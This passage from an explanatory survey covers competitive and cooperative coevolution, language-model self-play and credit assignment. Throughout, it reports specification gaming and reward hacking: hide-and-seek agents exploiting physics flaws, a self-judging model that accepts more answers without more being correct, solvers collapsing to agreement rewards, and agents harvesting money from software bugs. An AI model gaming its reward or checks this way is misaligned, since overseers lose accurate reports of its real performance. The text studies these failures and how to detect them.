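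Agents could ride a box, or "box surf", because the simulator let them push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground. An agent could therefore stand on a box, grip it, and drag it along while riding on top, which no person could do. OpenAI counts this among the six strategies, and it is a good move within the game. But in the last two stages, one side was exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics and the other was then guarding against it.

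Agents found other flaws too. The technology site Packt Hub lists several from OpenAI's account:

- Hiders abused the way objects collide to force ramps out of the play area altogether.
- Seekers ran a ramp at a wall at just the right angle and launched themselves into the air.
- Before the builders added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and simply kept running.

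These are cases of specification gaming. Competition makes them more likely to turn up, because a team that discovers a flaw wins with it and so keeps using it. Surfing can raise a seeker's score just as skilled seeking does, so someone has to watch the games to tell the two apart.

It is also unclear how much the agents had learned beyond hide-and-seek. OpenAI retrained them on other tasks with boxes and locks, and on many of these they did slightly better than agents that had not played hide-and-seek. The hide-and-seek agents could place boxes precisely to build a shelter in the game, but could not quickly apply that skill elsewhere.

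Some researchers have tried to let rivalry arise without setting up a contest. In *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, Channon and Damper describe Geb, a grid world with no scoring rule, where agents can turn, move, mate and kill. In every run, the first species to dominate spun in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Later, "rebels" appeared that turned to face a spinning neighbour and kept facing it. After that, the two researchers could no longer work out what the agents were doing. They also could not tell whether the agents were still improving, which a score would have made easier.

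### Language models that set each other problems

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces current work on coevolving language models back to Hillis. In some systems, an attacker writes prompts meant to make a model misbehave, and a defender learns to refuse them. In others, one model invents problems for another to solve. Practice problems with known answers are expensive to collect, and a fixed set stops being useful once the model can solve every problem in it, much as Hillis's random tests did.

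*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three roles with different instructions. A Proposer writes a question, a Solver answers it, and a Judge marks both the question and the answer without seeing a correct answer. The marks become rewards for reinforcement learning, and after each step the system updates the shared model for all three roles together.

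The Solver's reward is half the Judge's mark and half a check that the answer is in the right format. The Proposer's reward is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

reward = (quality + difficulty + format) / 3

The Judge marks the question's quality, and difficulty is 1 minus the Solver's average mark on the question. If a clear question has quality 0.9 and the right format, and the Solver averages 0.4 on it, the Proposer gets (0.9 + 0.6 + 1) / 3 = 0.83. If the question is just as clear but easier, and the Solver averages 0.9, the Proposer gets only 0.67.

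A nonsensical question might have a quality of 0.2 and a Solver average of 0.1, which would give it a score of (0.2 + 0.9 + 1) / 3 = 0.70. The formula can thus reward nonsense more than a sound but easy question. A separate filter keeps such nonsense out of the Solver's training pool by excluding any question with a quality mark below 0.7.

The team measured the results on 22 standard tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge:

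| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 55.33 |
| Ordinary training on 967 real questions with their answers | 53.87 |
| Absolute Zero, an earlier system that checks answers by running code | 57.72 |
| Three roles, starting from 16 questions the model wrote itself | 58.51 |
| Three roles, with the 967 real questions as occasional examples, no answers | 59.87 |
| The same, but without training the Solver | 57.79 |
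| The same, but without the quality filter | 56.15 |

The best version gained about 4.5 points and kept improving for more than 250 training steps. Rivalry between Proposer and Solver can't explain the whole gain, because the model still gained about 2.5 points when the team left the Solver's role untrained. Practice at writing and marking questions seems to have helped the model answer them. Some of the gain could also come from better formatting, since the tests counted only what the model placed between the required markers, but a version with no reward for format still reached 59.44.

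The Judge is the weak point because its reward depends only on whether it writes exactly one score in the expected place, not on whether that score is right. The 22 tests had known answers, but they checked only the finished model. During training, a Solver could learn to write wrong answers that the Judge scores highly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced this failure with a model that judged its own answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%.

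### What keeps the rivals honest

Hillis didn't have this problem because any numbers a parasite chose had one correct sorted order, so his tests could not be wrong. A language model that writes tests for another model's code can give the wrong expected answer, such as 5 for 2 + 2, and every correct program would then fail. Systems that evolve a coder against a tester, such as CURE, therefore can't just reward the tester for each failure it causes. They need an independent way to tell faults in the code from faults in the test.

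For problems about code, the simplest independent check is to run the program. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a proposer write short Python programs and a solver predict what they print. In some runs, a gate admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran without error and printed the same output when run twice. The solver's accuracy started at about 0.14. It rose to between 0.67 and 0.71 with the gate, and fell below 0.01 in every version without it.

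Once the gate was in place, the reward mattered surprisingly little. One version of the solver was trained without the true outputs. It wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that matched it, so an answer given 12 times earned 0.75. With the gate, this solver still reached 0.67, presumably because the model's most common answer to a clear problem tends to be right. Without the gate, it learned to give the same answer all 16 times, which earns the full reward whether or not the answer is correct.

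Ungated runs also failed when the solver was rewarded for true outputs. The pool filled with programs whose output varied between executions, for instance because it depended on the order in which Python stored some items, so the solver had nothing stable to learn. In a simpler programming language where each program has exactly one possible output, ungated solvers rewarded for true answers stayed near their starting level, while those rewarded for agreement still collapsed.

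Pu and colleagues also found that tracking the gap between the reward for agreement and the true accuracy reveals the collapse early. When they let through 5% of the programs that should have failed the gate, the gap grew from 0.16 to 0.44, although scores on separate test problems still looked good. A builder who watched only the test scores would have noticed the collapse much later.

These results help explain the table above. The quality filter in *Multi-Agent Evolve* is also a gate, and removing it hurt performance more than removing any other single part the team tested. But the model being trained operates that gate. The gate kept working for a few hundred steps on one small model, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about a longer run, where the Solver has more time to learn what the Judge will accept.

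Checking a formal mathematical proof is a stricter test than running code. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. A solver attempted about 3,300 theorems. For each theorem it had not yet proved, a "conjecturer" invented a related, easier problem. The conjecturer earned no reward if all eight of the solver's attempts failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, its reward rose with the share of failed attempts, so a problem solved in two of eight attempts earned 0.75.

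The rivalry went wrong even though every proof that counted was correct. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Late in training, more than 80% of the invented problems required proving a long string of alternatives ("this or that or the other"), compared with under 10% of the real theorems. These problems were hard enough to earn the reward but taught the solver little.

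To fix this, the team added a third model, the guide, which scored each invented problem for relevance and clarity. They multiplied the conjecturer's reward by this score and did not train the guide any further, so it could not drift along with the other models. The problems stayed close to the real theorems in form. The effect on the results was smaller. Based on a projection from the training curve, the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. The team treats differences below 1.1 points with caution, so this 1.6-point difference is only just large enough to take seriously.

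After 200 rounds the solver, a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could prove in four attempts at each. The small model had by then made 1,600 attempts at each theorem, so the comparison favors it. A fairer comparison is with the same small model trained just as carefully but without invented problems, whose projected maximum solve rate was about 7% lower.

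A conjecturer can also stop inventing new problems. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the conjecturer saw theorems that the solver had already proved, and its reward depended on how well training on a new problem would serve the same goals as training on those theorems. It could learn to copy them. Giving more weight to novelty reduced the copying, and the system then matched the coverage of a method that rewards only difficulty, using 40% less computing time.

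## Checking that the rivals are still improving

A proof checker applies the same standard to a mathematical solver throughout its training. But someone who evolves predators against prey has only the results of their chases, and, as with the four pursuit programs, those results cannot show whether either side is improving.

In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless". Biologists speak of the Red Queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

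*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), which compares ways to evolve simulated predator and prey robots, distinguishes three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. Builders usually want global progress, but they often select agents using scores that measure only local progress.

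### Number games

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) introduces "number games" that make these problems easy to see. In the simplest game, each agent is just a number, the higher number wins, and a mutation moves the number up or down a little. Selection depends only on wins and losses, but an observer can read the numbers and see how good each agent really is.

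The win rate between two coevolving populations doesn't show whether either is improving. Suppose each individual is a number, the higher number wins, and both populations are around 20, so each wins half its games. Each still wins half if both climb to 80 or both slide to 5. A population's win rate can also rise without any improvement. If one population stays at 30 while the other drifts down from 30 to 15, the first goes from winning half its games to winning all of them.

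Now suppose the agents in one population have numbers from 10 to 20 and those in the other all have 100. An agent with 20 is better than an agent with 10, but both score zero, so selection can't favor the better one. The agents with 100 all have perfect scores, so selection has stopped for them too. This loss of selection in both populations is called disengagement. Both populations then change at random, and if most mutations are harmful, both get worse until some of their numbers happen to overlap again.

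A builder can spot disengagement because the scores within each population no longer differ. This also happens when one side has found an unbeatable strategy, so the builder still has to find out whether the contest is stuck or finished. The usual remedy is to supply opponents of graded strength. For example, against opponents with strengths of 12, 14, 16 and 18, an agent with a strength of 10 wins no games, one with 15 wins two and one with 20 wins all four. Another remedy is to stop rewarding total victory, as Bailey and colleagues did with their conjecturer.

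### Change without progress

Cycling can happen when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 players for rock-paper-scissors. Each player consisted of three percentages, its chances of choosing rock, paper or scissors. Every player met every opponent for ten bouts, and high scorers were more likely to reproduce.

The safest player in rock-paper-scissors chooses all three moves equally often. It scores 0.5 on average against every opponent, counting a draw as half a win. Suppose the opposing population plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. A player that always chooses paper then scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and displaces the safe player. The opponents switch to scissors, the first population switches to rock, and so on. In a representative run, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations and kept adapting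 for all 256 generations without getting any better.

A population can even get steadily worse this way. In Watson and Pollack's intransitive number game, each agent holds two numbers. A match compares either the agents' first numbers or their second numbers, whichever are closer together, and the higher number wins. An agent holding (6, 3) beats one holding (5, 5) because their first numbers are closer and 6 is higher than 5. Then (4, 4) beats (6, 3) on the second number. Each new agent has beaten the one before it, yet (4, 4) is worse than (5, 5) in both numbers. Two more steps lead to (3, 3).

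Over-specialization is easier to recognize in more lifelike agents. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of creatures that, like Karl Sims's, compete for a cube. They scored each creature against the other population's current champion. Early in one run, a champion appeared that could beat every opposing champion they sampled from all 500 generations. Selection soon replaced it with a creature that got even closer to the cube against the current opponent. The other population then evolved a strategy that worked against the new champion but would have failed against the old one.

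Forgetting also leaves a population unable to beat opponents its ancestors could beat, but it can happen without the newer agents being better at anything. In one variant of the number game, the opponent's larger number determines which numbers are compared. If every opponent holds (40, 10), only the agents' first numbers matter. Agents holding (45, 60) and (45, 0) score the same, and mutation gradually lowers the second number. When an opponent holding (10, 30) appears, there may be no agent left with a second number high enough to beat it.

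Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed competitive fitness sharing, a scoring rule that protects rare skills. Each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the agents that beat it. If nine agents beat only opponent X and a tenth beats only Y, the nine get 1/9 of a point each and the tenth gets a full point. The rule protects the skill of beating Y only while Y is still among the opponents, so it slows forgetting but does not prevent it.

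Finally, two populations can both stop improving at a mediocre level. Suppose that mutations in the simplest number game change a number by at most 5, and that any agent holding a number from 50 to 60 crashes and loses. Both populations climb to 49 and stop. The games are even and the champions of generations 200 and 500 are equally good, so a builder might conclude that 49 is the best possible number. But these champions would lose to an agent from another run that holds 61. Keeping a variety of agents, including some that currently do badly, gives a population more starting points for getting past such a barrier.

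### Tournaments across generations

In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a test that can reveal cycling and forgetting. The builder saves the champion, or best agent, on each side in every generation. After the run, each champion plays the opposing champions from its own generation and every earlier one. For example, the best predator of generation 5 plays the best prey of generations 0 to 5. The builder then shades the results on a grid. If progress was steady, the shading changes smoothly, because champions beat older opponents by larger margins. A regular cycle produces diagonal bands, because champions beat recent opponents but lose to some older ones.

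Real grids are seldom so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift can also produce tartan, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. A builder who sees tartan knows that progress was not steady, but needs other evidence to find out why.

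A fuller version, the master tournament, also matches champions against opponents from later generations. Miconi and Channon used only every tenth champion, which cut the computation a hundredfold. They could no longer detect brief changes, but they could still see whether newer creatures beat older ones.

But champions may not be typical of their populations. Bader-Natal and Pollack argue in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that records of the best agents alone cannot reveal all the common failures. They instead play whole populations against each other and average the results. With 20 agents a side and 500 generations, the full comparison takes 500² × 20 × 20 = 100 million games. Keeping only the latest 50 generations reduces this to 19 million, but part of a longer cycle might then look like steady progress.

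All of these tests stay within a single run, so none measures global progress. Miconi and Channon therefore also played their champions against champions from a different run. Several creatures in one population had beaten every opponent from their own run. Two of them came close to the maximum of 150 wins in the wider test, but the others did much worse, which shows that a perfect record within one run can simply mean that the rivals were weak.

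### Training against more than the latest opponent

The tests so far find failures after they have happened. Rosin and Belew's "hall of fame" tries to prevent them by making old opponents part of the scoring:

1. Save a copy of each generation's best agent in an archive.
2. Draw some opponents, say ten, at random from the other side's archive.
3. Score the new agents against them.
4. Add the new champion to the archive and repeat.

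Each generation takes the same amount of computation however large the archive becomes. But by generation 500 the newest champion has only a 2% chance of being among the ten opponents, so agents rarely practise against the latest strategy. Miconi and Channon also describe an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano in which a hall of fame made historical progress more reliable, in that robots got better at beating their ancestors' opponents. This didn't guarantee global progress, because in some circumstances those robots lost to robots that had evolved without a hall of fame.

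*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compared the hall of fame with three other methods. One capped the archive at 25,000 opponents and discarded weaker ones, and another filled a shared archive from ten separate populations. The third, the Generalist method, used no archive. It kept 80 agents on each side and trained copies of ten of them against ten strong opponents. Every 20 generations, it tested the copies against all 80 opponents and kept those that did better than the worst existing agents. These tests increased the number of games by less than a tenth.

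All four methods eventually made global progress, but the Generalist method did best. The likely reason is that it tests agents partly on opponents they haven't trained against, so a change that helps only against the training opponents is less likely to survive. The comparison covered only one task, though, and the researchers who ran it had helped develop the Generalist method.

A simpler option is to keep a few fixed reference agents. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) scores agents against "markers" that are kept across generations and replaced cautiously. A marker eventually stops being useful because the agents being compared all beat it. In the number game, a marker on 50 helps compare agents on 40 and 60, but agents on 60 and 90 both beat it.

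Agents can also be evolved against random opponents instead of coevolving ones. *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, by Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, responds to evidence that agents evolved this way generalized better than agents from competitive coevolution. Random opponents are varied, so agents can't learn to rely on the habits of one rival. But random opponents never get stronger, so agents eventually have little left to learn from them.

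A league adds opponents with a specialized role. AlphaStar, a 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained its main agents against past versions of its agents and against "exploiters". Zong and colleagues explain that the past versions prevented forgetting, while the exploiters targeted the main agents' weaknesses. An exploiter can be useful even if it plays badly against everyone else. But exploiters need training too, so adding one for each main agent roughly doubles the total training.

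### Computing the right mixture of opponents

Someone still has to decide how often agents should meet each opponent. Policy-space response oracles, a method from 2017, calculates this from the results:

1. Play every agent in the population against every other.
2. Compute an equilibrium mixture, which means a set of probabilities for choosing among the agents such that no agent in the population can beat the mixture on average.
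3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against the mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population and repeat.

Suppose the population starts with one agent that always plays rock. The first new agent plays paper. The equilibrium mixture of rock and paper is all paper, so the next agent plays scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. No new agent can beat this mixture, so the process stops. If the builder had trained each new agent only against the newest one, the next agent after scissors would have played rock, and the cycle would have repeated.

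The result is a population rather than a single best agent. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) argues that rating individuals is unreliable in games with cycles, and instead compares populations, with each playing its best mixture of agents against the other. Adding an agent can strengthen a population by this measure but never weaken it, so measured progress can't cycle.

An equilibrium mixture is safe, but it can fail to exploit weak opponents. The one-third mixture scores only 0.5 against an opponent that always plays rock, while paper would win every time. A builder who expects clever opponents may accept that, but one who expects ordinary opponents may prefer an agent that beats most of them.

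How varied the opponents need to be may depend on the players' skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose that games such as Go and StarCraft II are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles among players of similar skill. If they are right, cycles are most common among middling players, and a varied set of opponents matters most at that stage.

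The compute estimates below assume 500 generations for the tournaments and the hall of fame. They don't include repeating games to average out luck, except where the table mentions it.

| Procedure | Cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Master tournament between champions | 250,000 games | problems in the rest of the population |
| Master tournament, every tenth champion | 2,500 games | brief losses of skill |
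| Tournament between whole populations of 20, every tenth generation | 1 million games | weaknesses that no opponent in the run exploits |
| Hall of fame, 40 new agents and 10 opponents | 200,000 games per side, as part of training | weaknesses that no archived opponent exploits |
| League with one exploiter per main agent | about twice the training | weaknesses the exploiters fail to find |
| Equilibrium over 100 agents, 20 games per pair | 99,000 games, plus training the agents | strategies that training has not found |
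| Four populations from two runs, 50 champions each | 15,000 games | weaknesses that both runs share |

### Do language-model arms races produce general skill?

Developers training language models to attack and defend have run into the same problems. Zong and colleagues describe one system that replays past failures so that the model doesn't forget hard cases, and another that trains a defender against a varied population of attackers so that it doesn't adapt to just one. To find out whether such a contest also produces general skill, developers need to test the models against opponents from outside it.

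In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues from MIT and the company Sakana AI ran such a test using Core War, a programming game from 1984. In the game, small programs called warriors share one simulated computer's memory and can overwrite each other's instructions. A warrior wins by making the others crash and being the last one running. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them, but did not itself learn.

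The team first evolved warriors against fixed targets, with a separate run against each of 294 programs written by people. For 96.3% of these programs, at least one evolved warrior won or tied. But the average warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them, because most warriors had learned to deal with little besides their training opponent.

The team then set up an arms race. In each round, the language model evolved a new warrior to defeat the champions of earlier rounds. The winner joined the opponents for later rounds and was not changed again. The researchers ran this 96 times, starting from a different human program each time, and tested the champions against 317 human programs not used in training. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of these programs. One warrior that the team picked out as an example beat about 80% of them and tied another 4%.

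This is good evidence of global progress within Core War, because the human programs stayed the same while the warriors changed. It doesn't measure skill at other tasks.

When each new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors triples fell by 77%. But general skill also rose in the runs where warriors faced only the latest champion, so cycles among champions don't prove that progress has stopped. Skill may have risen in those runs because every round began with copies of all the earlier champions, so their code could be reused even when they were no longer opponents.

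Variety within each round mattered too. The search sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best warrior of each kind. When it kept only the best warrior overall, it did markedly worse, especially in later rounds. A strong program may have to descend from a mediocre one of an unusual kind, which a search that keeps only the current best would discard.

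Warriors from separate runs also grew more alike in which human programs they could beat, although their code remained just as varied. Kumar and colleagues see this as a weak tendency towards one general-purpose way of fighting. Such convergence would also make champions from other runs less useful as test opponents, since similar warriors may share the same weaknesses. Opponents from another source, such as human programmers, would then be more valuable.

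Such tests take a lot of computing. A warrior's starting position affects the result, so the team averaged over 20 positions, which brings the total to 317 × 20 = 6,340 simulated battles per warrior. The researchers also tried to predict a warrior's general skill from its code alone. Their best predictor accounted for about 46% of the variation in skill, which might be enough to weed out poor candidates before simulating any battles.

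## Setting up agents as a team and dividing the credit

Agents that compete each get their own result, but a team gets one shared result. If five warehouse robots deliver 300 parcels in an hour, the total doesn't show which robots did the work. If one robot blocked a door for the whole hour, a builder who copies the team copies that robot too. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to the group's result.

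### Evolving each part with borrowed partners

Cooperative coevolution splits a job among separate populations, each evolving one part of the solution. Potter and De Jong set out the general model in *A Cooperative Coevolutionary Approach to Function Optimization* (1994). In *Cooperative Coevolution*, they say they want the parts to "emerge" rather than be designed by hand.

Suppose a warehouse needs pickers, carriers and packers, and each role has its own population of 32 programs. The populations evolve separately, except that they borrow partners from each other for testing. A picker delivers nothing on its own, so the builder teams it with a carrier and a packer and gives the picker the team's score. Trying every possible team would take 32³ = 32,768 trials per generation, but trying each program with two sets of partners takes only 3 × 32 × 2 = 192.

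The builder then has to combine several team scores into one fitness. The climbing game shows the problem with averaging them, which is the obvious choice. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) uses this game as a test. Two agents each choose a, b or c without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the score in the table.

| First agent plays | Second plays a | Second plays b | Second plays c | Average | Best |
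|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 11 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 | 7 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |

If partners choose evenly among the options, c gives both agents their best average score, although the best pair is a with a. Both populations therefore fill up with c and score 5. The first population can then switch to b, which raises the score to 6, and the second can follow, which raises it to 7. They stop there because an agent that tries a on its own gets −30.

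*Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* calls the winners of this process "jacks-of-all-trades". They do reasonably well with an average partner, while programs that would excel with the right partner die out. R. Paul Wiegand named this problem relative overgeneralization. Panait and colleagues point out that it isn't always a problem, because robustness sometimes matters more than the best possible result. In a warehouse that reshuffles its robots every day, for example, c is a sensible choice because it never scores below zero.

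A builder who wants the best pair can instead score each program by its result with its best partner. Then a scores 11, b scores 7 and c scores 5, so a wins. But a program that plays a gets its 11 only if it meets a partner that also plays a. Ten random partners will include at least one 98% of the time if a third of the partners play a, but only 40% of the time if 5% do. Extra partners therefore help most early in a run, before the populations have narrowed.

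Panait and colleagues tested this on a problem with a broad hill 950 high and a narrow one 1,050 high, and gave every method 17,600 team trials. With one partner per program, the final score averaged 960, which suggests only about one run in ten found the narrow hill. With ten partners, it averaged 1,042. The best method used ten partners for the first five generations and two after that, and averaged 1,047. This schedule beat every fixed number of partners on three of five test problems, and all but one of them on a fourth. On the fifth, no method stood out.

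Best-partner scoring easily overrates lucky results. In a noisy version of the climbing game, two agents that both play b are equally likely to receive 14 or 0. Their average is still 7, but a single 14 outranks the 11 that a better team earns reliably, so the builder ends up with a team that averages 4 points less per game.

To deal with noise, Panait and colleagues built learners that ignore low scores at first and count more of them as they try an action more often. In one run, both learners came to value b at nearly 14. They played it repeatedly, began to count the zeros, and eventually switched to a. When every pair's score was noisy, about 93.5% of runs ended with both learners choosing a, compared with only around 40% for an earlier method that favours actions with high past scores. The newer method takes many trials, though. The learners played 7,500 games to settle a choice among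 three actions.

A builder can check for overgeneralization by saving the highest-scoring team seen so far and replaying it many times. If the saved team still averages 11 while the current population averages 7, selection has discarded a better team, but if its average drops to 7, its high score was luck.

### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

Even with well-chosen partners, each agent still receives the whole team's score, and in a large team most of that score depends on others. Suppose 100 robots deliver parcels, and each robot's hourly count typically varies by 3. The team's total then varies by about 30, because the random variations partly cancel. If one robot improves by 2 parcels an hour, it would need about a hundred times as many hours to detect the improvement in the total as in its own count.

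A robot's own count is also a poor reward, because the robot can raise it by pushing others out of the way. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) calls for rewards that are both "aligned" with the team's score and "learnable", meaning that an agent can easily see how its behaviour affects its reward. The robot's own count is easy to learn from but not aligned, and the team score has the opposite problem.

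David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a reward with both properties, which researchers now call a difference reward:

agent's reward = group's score − group's score without the agent

Suppose agents A and B both cover a site worth 10, and C covers one worth 4, so the group scores 14. Without A, B would still cover the first site and the group would still score 14, so A earns 0. B earns 0 for the same reason. Without C, the group would score 10, so C earns 4. If A moves to a free site worth 3, the group scores 17. Without A, it would score 14, so A now earns 3, which is what the group gained from the move.

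The two gains match because A's choice doesn't affect the number being subtracted. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer call this reward "wonderful life utility", since it compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed". According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, agents usually learn far more easily from this reward than from a team score.

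A difference reward guides an agent's choices, but it doesn't divide the result fairly. The standard fair division is the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. In the example, A adds 10 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 5. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists the Shapley value among the methods now in use.

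| Agent | Difference reward before A moves | After | Shapley value before A moves | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 17 | 14 | 17 |

The Shapley values always add up to the group's score, but agent A's value falls from 5 to 3 when it makes the move that helps the group. An agent trained to maximize its Shapley value would therefore not make that move.

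Difference rewards can still mislead agents that change at the same time. A and B each have a reason to leave the crowded site, which is worth 10. If both move to the site worth 3, nobody covers the first site, and the group's score falls from 14 to 7. If the total drops just after several agents made moves that should each have raised it, a builder can let fewer agents change at once.

Difference rewards also don't solve the climbing game. When both agents play b, neither can raise the group's score by changing only its own action, so neither can raise its difference reward. Dividing the credit is a separate problem from finding a change that two agents have to make together.

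The calculation also needs the score the team would have earned without A. In a simulator, the builder can find it by running the hour again without A, but doing this for each of 100 agents takes 100 extra runs. Nobody can rerun an hour in a real warehouse, so there the builder has to estimate the score from a model.

### Letting agents pay each other

Markets assign credit without anyone calculating what would have happened otherwise. In John Holland's classifier systems, simple rules bid for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to the rule that acted before it. The method is called the bucket brigade because payments pass back along the chain of rules, like buckets at a fire.

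Suppose three rules act in turn. Each starts with 100 units of money and bids a tenth of what it has, and the last one earns a reward of 50. After the first round, the last rule has 100 − 10 + 50 = 140. In the second round it bids 14, which goes to the middle rule and leaves it with 104. In the third round the middle rule bids 10.4, so the first rule makes a profit of 0.4 from a reward it never received directly.

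*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reports that in practice the chains were rarely stable beyond a few rules, and attributes this to unclear ownership. Many of Holland's rules were active at once and shared the reward, so a rule could profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm.

Their own system, Hayek, has only one owner at a time. The agents are small programs that start as random code, and they buy and sell control of the whole world:

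1. Each agent tries its program on a copy of the current world and estimates what the resulting state is worth.
2. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, takes control and carries out its actions.
4. The new owner keeps any reward from the world and collects the next winner's bid.

Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, and the system removes agents whose money falls below their starting capital. Suppose one agent buys the world for 20 and sells it to a second for 50. The second sells it to a third for 90, and the third finishes the job and collects 100. Their profits are 30, 40 and 10. A rival that could do the second agent's work could bid 60 and still profit, so competition pushes each price towards what the position is worth.

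Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on stacking coloured blocks. The agents had to copy a target stack by moving one block at a time, using two other stacks as working space, and earned a reward only for a complete copy. Training started with small problems. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks in three colours, while none of the competing methods solved problems with more than 8 blocks. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence, some removing wrong blocks, many adding correct ones, and a few declaring the job done.

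A hand-written function in the agents' language helped them by counting how many blocks were already correct. Without it, Hayek reached about 50 blocks. Another version of Hayek evolved the exact counting function itself, but ran so slowly that after a week it could reliably solve only 20-block problems, which is still well beyond the competitors. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes the first Hayek, which could solve block problems of any size but needed rewards for partial progress.

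Hayek depends on conserving money, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. If agents also trade only when they profit, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world. When Baum and Durdanovic set the tax on computing time too high, the system lost money and the economy collapsed, leaving nearly random agents. When extra money came in, sometimes through bugs in Hayek's code, the agents learned to collect it and stopped solving problems.

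Property rights mattered just as much. An owner can normally prevent a bad sale by outbidding everyone else, at no cost because it pays itself. In one experiment, the system instead picked each winner at random, with better odds for higher bids. It never got past six blocks, even with the counting function. If an owner bids 90 to keep a good position and a destructive agent bids 5, the destructive agent wins about 5% of the time, so the owner has less than a 1% chance of winning 100 such auctions in a row.

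A builder can monitor the economy through its prices. When Hayek was solving problems well, early bids were low and the last bid came close to the final reward, which showed that agents were recognizing progress. But good prices don't guarantee that evolution will find the next step. On Rubik's cube, Hayek unscrambled about half the cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation. Single ownership suits tasks in which one agent acts at a time, so it doesn't suit a warehouse where many robots move at once.

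### Crediting language-model agents

Many language-model teams still train on a shared reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a mathematics problem. A shared reward encourages free-riding because it credits the Thinker for every right answer, including those the Solver would have found alone.

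Their remedy is a difference reward. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the Thinker earns 1 when the Solver succeeds only with its help, 0 when its help changes nothing, and −1 when its help turns a right answer into a wrong one. This can't work for the Solver, because without it there is no answer, so its reward combines the results with and without the Thinker.

With the main training method, all four models scored 1 to 2.2 points higher on a 500-question test when trained with this credit than with the shared reward. Other results were mixed. On a smaller contest test, three models gained 10 to 15 points and one lost 12.5. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because it used extra computation to find out what the Solver would have done alone.

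*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is removed, the next agent receives an empty message, which it may never see in normal work, so part of any drop in the score comes from this odd input. The paper therefore replaces a message with others that the same agent might have written, and runs the rest of the team again. Suppose there are four possible messages with four runs each. If one message leads to the right answer in three of its runs, and the others do so in three of their twelve runs combined, the first message's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

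In a two-agent team, this method's ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking that used more compute, with 16 runs per message. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A model trained to predict the value of messages had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference. Teams trained with the new credit scored 82.8% on the 500-question test, compared with 74.5% for the better of two standard methods.

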